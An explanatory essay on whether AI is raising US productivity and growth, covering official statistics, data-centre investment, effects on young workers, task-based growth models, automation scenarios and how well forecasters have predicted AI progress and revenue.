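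In an earlier version of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that AI's gains were not yet visible in the national figures. In March 2026, partly because of a big upward revision, Imas decided that they were starting to appear. The bureau's March revisions to 2024 and most of 2025 came entirely from a lower count of hours, with output unchanged. A gain from AI would produce this pattern, but it would also result from any other gain in efficiency.

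The latest *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 5 November, reports that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, or about 0.9% in three months. Over the year to that quarter, it grew 2.1%. After the autumn revisions, growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. AI use increased throughout this period, so if AI were the main influence on productivity growth, it should have kept rising instead of peaking in 2024.

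Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement began three years before ChatGPT came out, and it only brings growth back to its average since 1947. AI could be contributing an amount too small to detect. The executives in the survey described earlier put its contribution at 0.2 percentage points a year, and the autumn revisions alone raised estimated growth by that much in both 2024 and 2025.

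### Spending on data centres

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, before anyone uses the AI, because building a data centre counts as investment even if it then stands empty. But GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a US data centre and half of that goes on foreign chips and other equipment, US GDP rises by about $50 million.

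Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) put the imported share at roughly half in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper that gives the views of Federal Reserve staff, not of the central bank. A Chinese summary of the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), reports that plans for new US data centres came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion the year before. In a middle scenario, projects announced by May 2026 would bring related investment to an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, or more than 2% of GDP. But projects can be delayed. Some gas turbines, which companies want for electricity, now take over five years to arrive instead of two, and some local governments have restricted data centres because of the power and water they need.

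Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by around 0.3 percentage points. Furman cautions that this is one model, and the estimate leaves out any gain in productivity.

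The effect is small partly because the US economy was already close to full employment. Extra demand then tends to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that, for now, lower housing investment is offsetting the surge in data centres. A fall in AI share prices and construction would roughly reverse Furman's result, so this part of AI's contribution to GDP could disappear even if the technology kept improving.

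The boom has also raised some prices. Consumer prices for video, audio, photographic and computing products rose nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after three years of falling about 3% a year. Memory chips and data storage cost more, and some software companies may be charging customers for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that the effect is large enough to raise overall inflation, though still limited.

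Those software prices create a problem for productivity statistics. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by prices. If a program costs 10% more because it now does 10% more for its users, real output has risen, but statisticians who treat the whole increase as inflation will record no growth.

### What the Federal Reserve paper concludes about AI use

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make up a noticeable part of the US software industry's output, but their customers still use AI lightly. 金融界, citing the paper, reports that over 40% of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day. Firms use it mainly in departments such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-term growth.

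Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread. But they think large and lasting effects are likely once firms build AI into their main work and reorganise around it.

The paper came out on 12 November, but most of its analysis was done in June, before the autumn's models and the upward revisions to the productivity figures for 2024 and 2025. The revisions do not overturn the paper's judgement, because they left the peak in 2024. The new models could not have had much effect on national figures that end in September.

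### Jobs and young workers

Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on the US labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. According to 金融界's report on the paper, employers have mostly cut back on hiring instead of laying people off. In a New York Fed survey that the paper cites, more firms reported retraining workers whose jobs AI might affect than dismissing them. The most affected occupations make up a limited share of US employment, so even a large change within them would have little effect on national totals.

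Timing alone can't show that AI caused the weaker hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were spreading, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need.

Studies of young workers come closer to isolating AI's effect. One that Carollo and colleagues cite followed people aged 22 to 25 in occupations whose tasks AI can often do. After language models arrived, their employment fell 16% relative to older people in the same occupations and to workers in occupations less exposed to AI. Because this figure measures a gap between groups, the number of jobs held by young workers may have fallen by a different amount. For example, a 10% fall among the young and 6% growth among the comparison workers would produce a gap of about 16 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the actual number of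 young software developers employed fell nearly 20% from 2024.

AI could plausibly affect young workers first, because new employees tend to get simple, standard tasks, whereas experienced staff know things about the firm that nobody has written down. But almost any slowdown in hiring also hurts the young first, because they are the ones looking for a first job. Comparing age groups within an occupation controls for causes that affect everyone in it equally, such as a general fall in demand for programmers, but not for a hiring freeze. Trends in software employment are particularly hard to interpret because the industry is highly exposed to AI and many of its companies over-hired.

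*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) notes that US job creation was near zero in 2025, but so was labour force growth. With few extra people looking for work, weak job growth need not mean employers wanted fewer workers.

Some evidence, however, counts against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to replace people. Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, cites a Financial Times analysis of nearly 22,000 US companies, in which the heaviest investors in AI increased their white-collar staff by 10.2% and their entry-level staff by 12%. But growing companies can afford both AI and new staff, and they may be taking business from competitors that are shrinking.

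The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share had been falling for years before language models existed, though the new low is also consistent with AI replacing labour.

Weak productivity figures don't rule out a real loss of jobs to AI. Suppose AI had replaced workers in 1% of the country's jobs since late 2022 without reducing output. Productivity would be only about 1% higher after nearly four years, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Revisions to the data could easily obscure a gain that small.

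### A delayed effect

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up only after roughly another decade of investment (Messer, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*). Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

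*千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom as saying that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. ChatGPT, which turned four last month, is still within that period.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why measured productivity might fall before it rises, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units of a product a day. If it buys an AI system and ten workers spend a year retraining colleagues, cleaning up records and redesigning the work, the other 90 make 90 units a day. The firm still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%.

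The ten workers produced a better way of working, which is valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output. When the ten return to their old jobs, the new system lets all 100 workers make 115 units, and measured productivity is 15% above its starting level. The statistics now overstate the firm's productivity, because part of the gain is a return on an unrecorded investment. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting level, so its graph is roughly J-shaped.

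*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) builds this mechanism into a model of the whole economy. In the model, a new technology makes firms potentially more productive, but they have to invest in training and reorganisation to realise the gains. Measured TFP falls and then rises. Inflation rises at first because spending comes before the gains. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan consider the investment boom and ordinary TFP growth since 2022 consistent with the early part of a J-curve.

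Growth would also be ordinary if AI did very little, though, and a dip would have been better evidence for the J-curve. It is unclear whether many firms have begun the expensive reorganisation that causes the dip, since nine in ten workers do not use AI daily. The delay so far may be mostly because firms have not started reorganising.

### A small effect

Frey expects AI's gains to disappoint even in the long run, arguing that AI creates a bottleneck that personal computers and the internet largely avoided. Checking AI's work could be one such bottleneck, because someone has to read a language model's report for errors, whereas a spreadsheet adds up a column correctly every time. Frey also points out that the computer boom was brief. Output per hour rose by around 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then growth slowed.

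In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He based this on the tasks that models could do at the time, so his conclusion has aged faster than Frey's argument, which depends less on what models can do.

History doesn't show whether AI will eventually raise productivity. People remember electricity and computers because they eventually transformed the economy, but many other inventions had no visible effect on productivity after five years or even after fifty.

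### Data that could separate them

How long the statistics need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over n years then has a typical error of 1/√n points. For an effect of e points a year to stand out at twice that error, it has to last this many years:

n = (2/e)²

An effect of 1.5 points a year, about as large as the computer boom, would stand out in just under two years, while an effect of half a point would take 16 years. An AI boom should therefore show up in national totals fairly soon after it starts, but those totals may never be enough to establish whether AI has had a modest effect.

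Industry figures could help sooner. If the J-curve is right, productivity in the industries that adopt AI most heavily, such as software, finance and professional services, should dip and then pull ahead of other industries. If AI's effect is small, their productivity should look much like that of the rest, even when most of their staff use AI every day. But output in these industries is hard to measure, as with the amount of legal work a law firm does in a year.

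A slowdown in data-centre construction would also help show where productivity growth is coming from, since growth that depends on strong demand should fade while growth from using AI should continue. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series should show the difference earlier than the headline figures. Records of how much staff time firms spend on training and reorganisation would be the most direct test of the J-curve, because the later rise in productivity depends on that hidden investment.

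### Benefits outside GDP

If a parent replaces a $60 tutoring session with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $60, even if the child learns just as much. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates that the annual US consumer surplus from generative AI had reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

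Estimates of this kind come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to give something up. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson explained in The Wall Street Journal their earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024. Users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and 12 months gives about $97 billion.

The method has known weaknesses. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Some people value AI because it helps them at work, and GDP may already include part of that benefit. A few people with very high valuations can also dominate the total. The median value per user tripled in the year to early 2026 while the total rose only 54%, so unless the number of users fell sharply, the highest valuations must have grown much more slowly than the median.

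Even taken at face value, the estimate is too small to imply a hidden boom. US GDP is roughly $31 trillion, so $172 billion is a little over half a percent. The one-year increase of $60 billion would have added about 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth.

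## Economic models that turn task gains into growth

Economists can't yet tell from national statistics whether AI's effect on productivity is delayed or just small, so they also calculate how much growth should follow from its effects on individual tasks. Two papers did this in 2024 using the same formula, and their estimates differed by a factor of ten.

### The task formula

Suppose drafting documents accounts for 5% of what an economy spends on production, and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 1% less (20% of 5%), so TFP rises by about 1%. Adding up all the tasks gives:

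gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

In symbols:

ΔTFP ≈ Σ ωᵢcᵢ = S × C

Here ωᵢ is task i's share of total spending, and cᵢ is the fraction by which AI cuts its cost. S is the combined share of the affected tasks, and C is their average saving. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. It works best when the savings are small.

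*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) splits each half of this formula in two. In its calculation, AI can help with 20% of tasks and will be profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years. Where firms use it, labour costs fall by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

If AI affects 4.6% of the economy and cuts costs there by 14.4%, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

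Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, chose different inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
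| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The first input matters most. Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings of which tasks language models could speed up significantly, while the 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires.

A study of computer vision, software that interprets images, found that AI was worth its cost in 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises that share to about half within ten years.

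Acemoglu estimates labour savings by averaging the results of two early trials, one in writing and one in customer support. Aghion and Bunel add the trial in which programmers did a set exercise 56% faster. They also use the larger gain that the support agents reached after a few months.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which includes Acemoglu's estimate. They also made a simpler estimate by assuming AI will match an earlier boom. Matching electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 points a year, and matching computers and the internet in the United States would add 0.8.

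### Which inputs have aged

Given newer evidence, a limit of 20% for the whole decade looks too low. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a measure based on how people use Claude at work. It put AI's reach at 14% of US tasks by late 2025, even though it counts assistance at half weight and leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude.

Low use of AI is harder to dismiss than the evidence from computer vision, which was always an odd guide to language models. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the tasks it could handle. On that assumption, AI was involved in roughly 1.4% of the country's work, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu allowed for over ten years.

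The trials used to estimate the labour savings are also old, but METR's later results don't clearly support a higher estimate. They range from a 4% time saving in its second trial to a threefold speed-up that workers reported in its survey.

Changing only Acemoglu's first input to 60% gives a TFP gain of 2% over ten years, or 0.2 percentage points a year. His other inputs are enough to keep the gain small.

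### Bottlenecks

The formula becomes unreliable when savings are large, because the tasks AI doesn't speed up start to limit the total gain. For example, a job might need five hours of research and five hours of meetings. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the research takes half an hour and the whole job takes 5.5 hours instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the meetings would still take five hours, so the job could be done only twice as fast.

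For a share s of the time made k times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This assumes that every job needs the same mix of research and meetings. Across an economy, people can shift towards tasks that now take less time, such as by doing more research and holding fewer meetings. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. At σ = 0 the mix is fixed. Higher values weaken the bottleneck, as this table shows for an economy in which AI speeds up half of the work.

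| Elasticity of substitution | Output if half the work is ten times faster | Output if half the work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

Estimates of σ range from below one to above one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5.

If the mix of tasks stays fixed, the most AI can deliver is a twofold gain when it handles half the work, a tenfold gain at 90% and a hundredfold gain at 99%. Automating the last few steps of a job therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first few, but the last steps also tend to be the hardest to automate. Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the great majority of jobs, with the exception of software engineering, contain parts that are difficult or impossible to automate.

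### New tasks and faster research

The task formula leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were about half as numerous as automated ones from 1987 to 2017. In their model, new tasks give work back to people but don't directly make the economy more productive. But a new task could also mean a new product that people value, so estimates of this kind may miss part of AI's benefit.

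Speeding up research could matter more than making existing tasks cheaper, because it could keep growth high for longer. Making a task cheaper raises output once. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which made productivity grow faster while people were adopting it. Growth then returned to its old rate, but productivity stayed at a higher level. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

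Korinek and colleagues find a surprisingly small effect from research by 2030. They assume that ideas get harder to find, so 10% more research produces only about 3.5% more ideas, and that increase takes decades. In their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

However, their model leaves out an important loop, in which AI improves AI research and the better AI then automates more work. They say this probably makes their estimate a lower bound.

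Physical work also limits research. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the non-physical work, research output could rise up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. In the simple bottleneck formula, a 15-fold limit means AI can't speed up about 7% of the work, and a three- or fourfold limit means it can't speed up a quarter to a third.

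### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published Korinek and colleagues' paper in September. Anthropic gains if people expect AI to be powerful, though a forecast of mass unemployment does little to promote the company. The authors say the views are their own, and they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

The model extends the task formula. Each year AI performs more of the economy's cognitive work, meaning work in management, the professions, sales and offices. It helps workers with some tasks and replaces them in others. Replacing workers moves income from wages to the owners of capital, and firms need more equipment. Workers who lose cognitive jobs need time to find other work, such as construction or care. Because wages in cognitive jobs are slow to fall, firms also lay off people they might have kept at lower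 pay.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of that work AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
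| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is 3.1% higher than it would be without AI, and GDP is 8.3% higher. Most of the difference between these two gains comes from extra capital, which the task formula leaves out.

The three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026 and barely diverge before the end of 2027, so we can't yet tell from today's statistics which is closest to reality. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario.

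For the extreme scenario to happen, the share of work done with AI has to rise from about 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. AI must also more than double productivity on that work, do nearly all of it alone and create no new tasks for people.

The assumption about capital is even more demanding. In the extreme scenario, the country's capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital equals nearly two years of GDP, most of it added in three and a half years. By comparison, the data-centre investment described in the previous section would reach less than 3% of GDP a year by the end of 2027.

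Korinek and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. Better chips could also reduce the amount of capital needed, but this can't be represented in the model because it has only one kind of capital. Still, long waits for gas turbines suggest that construction would be a problem. When Korinek and colleagues made capital respond only a third as strongly, the GDP gain fell from 32% to 21%, and the average wage went from 10% above its level without AI to 9% below it.

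The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast wages adjust. If wages in cognitive jobs fell immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment among them would reach 24%. The model therefore provides stronger evidence that automation on this scale would hurt cognitive workers than it does about whether they would lose their jobs or earn less.

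### Whether growth could exceed 10%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), economist Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, even though they believe AI's capabilities are already exploding.

Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

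Moll and Imas accept that standard theory doesn't rule this out. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit disappears. In a fully automated economy, for example, every $100 of equipment might produce $40 of goods a year. If owners put half of that into new equipment and $5 worth of the old wore out, both equipment and output would grow by 15% a year.

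They doubt that the five conditions needed for this will all be met in practice. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on things AI can produce, instead of on human company, messy jobs or scarce materials. Somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. AI must also automate research and so make technology advance explosively.

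The last condition seems unnecessary for a brief burst of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no contribution from research, though that rate would be hard to sustain without one. The first condition matters much more, because the tasks AI has automated least include much of the physical work.

Moll has also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet doesn't fully test the claim, since growth of 12% would contradict the claim without making Moll lose.

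The best reply from those who expect explosive growth is that automation doesn't have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, a model of AI's effect on the economy, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI's standard setting for bottlenecks corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does 30% of the work, and growth reaches 15%. Two separate models therefore suggest that partial automation could be enough for double-digit growth, at least while automation is spreading.

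Bottlenecks also give companies a reason to remove them. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are 34% higher than without AI, so a company that could automate some of that work would earn more from doing so.

History also offers some support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and was probably faster in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers. Many countries have also had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. That shows factories and cities can expand very quickly, but those countries were mostly copying methods that already worked elsewhere, while the richest economies would have to invent new methods as they grew.

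Both sides therefore largely agree on what would happen if AI quickly took over a third of all work, but disagree about how soon it will. For the next few years the evidence favours Moll and Imas, because AI does little of the country's work now and a boom would require a lot of capital. Over 15 years, "extremely unlikely" is too strong, because the share of work done with AI could reach 30% in less time than that even if it doubled only every three years.

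### Checking, demand and coordination

Frey calls the time people spend checking AI's work a "verification tax". If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, even a flawless and instant AI can make a worker at most five times as fast.

Checking AI's work also takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In April, for example, news broke that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed a court document with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers noticed before the firm did. Frey adds that companies that hire fewer junior staff because of AI may end up with nobody qualified to check its work.

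The need to check AI's work explains why AI can help a lot with standard customer questions and much less with complicated work. But one of Frey's main examples, the slowdown in METR's first trial, has probably disappeared with newer tools. People also have less checking to do when a program can do it, as Lean does for proofs. Frey's argument is strongest in medicine, law and finance, where someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

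In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, the economist Diane Coyle argues that economists focus too much on what AI can supply and too little on what people will want. She notes that electricity generation is only about 2% of the UK's GDP and printing 0.5%, although modern life depends on both. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, compared with less than half a second by the late 20th century.

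Once something is very cheap, making it even cheaper adds little to growth. Suppose people spend $50 on things AI can produce and $50 on everything else. AI then cuts the price of the first group to a tenth, and people buy three times as much of it. They now spend $15 on that group and still spend $50 on everything else, so its share of their spending falls from half to 23%. Another price cut of the same size would have less than half the effect. Coyle expects human relationships, trust and handmade things to become a larger part of the economy.

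A technology can still contribute substantially to growth while its share shrinks. People gained because they got far more light for their money. Coyle's argument is a good reason to expect a boom to fade, but it doesn't show how large the boom could get before then.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a different reason why impressive models have changed the economy so little. It distinguishes competence, which is how well an AI or a person does a task, from coordination, which is how well they work with others. Most benchmarks test a model working alone, so they mainly measure competence.

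An AI that outperforms individual workers may still not outperform a team. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, each has an overall competence of 1.8 when working alone. Together they average 5 on both skills, so their overall competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more competent than either person but less competent than the pair.

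Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Bigger firms can divide up work more finely, but people spend more time in meetings and information gets lost. With a coordination score q below 1, the best number of workers in the example is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − q) − 1

At the human specialists' score of 0.75, the best firm size is 6. It would be about 17 at 0.9 and about 174 at 0.99. At 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is somewhat ad hoc, but their general model has the same kind of threshold.

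Competence and coordination could change the economy in different ways. As AI becomes more competent, firms gradually replace people or rearrange their jobs, and some firms shrink because a manager can do more with AI agents. If AI passed the coordination threshold, very large firms made up mostly of AI agents could outcompete human ones, and many jobs could disappear suddenly. AI's effects could therefore become large even after staying small for a long time.

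Imas and colleagues present these as possibilities that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. AI seems well short of the coordination threshold. In one 2025 study they cite, adding more agents made performance 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on each other. They also report that OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems still find it hard to make them divide the work, because agents trained together easily end up working separately.

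## How well forecasters and commentators have judged AI's prospects

Economic models can't settle how soon AI will take over a large share of work, so people often rely on the judgement of those who follow the field closely. Some make forecasts with a number and a deadline, which anyone can check later. Over the past two years, these forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue, but most correctly expected little effect on jobs and economic growth so far.

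### Benjamin Todd's review

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

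Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he is also judging his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
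| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (median forecasts) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

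On the third question, AI had nearly reached the forecast level before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert and superforecaster expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by December, a faster rise than METR's long-run trend. On 8 May, METR published a result of over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the figure had doubled in under three weeks. Some of that suddenness comes from METR's publication schedule, since the model already had these abilities before METR measured them.

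The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI did so in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

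Todd also blames his failure to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the logistic curve used for ability scales, these steps are 0.7 and 0.8 units of ability, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year will therefore guess far too low.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is more debatable. He says that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher and found that only one of five settled forecasts came true. Three of the four misses came from company heads. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected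 AI to be writing 90% of code.

The two verdicts differ partly because Todd, unlike the Ledger, excuses forecasts that come true late. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Amodei's forecast was therefore roughly right about the direction but wrong about the date, and most companies use AI far less than Anthropic does. The forecast would have badly misled an employer who planned 2025 around it. The verdicts also differ because the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

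### Revenue after OpenAI's correction

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd says the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue takes sales over a short period, often a month, and projects them over a year.

In October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, down from the $70 billion that news outlets had given in September. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

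Todd's conclusion probably still holds after the correction. He puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September, and adding OpenAI's corrected figure gives a total of $115 billion. This total mixes two accounting methods, and nobody has published Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method. However, the total would fall below $90 billion only if Anthropic's figure shrank by more than 38%. If it shrank by the same proportion as OpenAI's did, the total would be about $96 billion. The claim about July is less certain because it depends on how much OpenAI was earning that month, and by which method.

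Todd himself forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year, which now looks much too high. Their revenue would have to nearly double in three months, and Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's had hardly changed in two months.

Forecasters had also underestimated revenue the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions for 2025. They were unusually bullish about AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

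An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of that error. The survey gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if they had started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

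### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third among the 421. In January 2026, she published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $110 billion, with a similar range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The two largest of these companies alone had roughly reached her best guess by September.

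Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks were more telling. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take a person over eight hours, at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, Cotra raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

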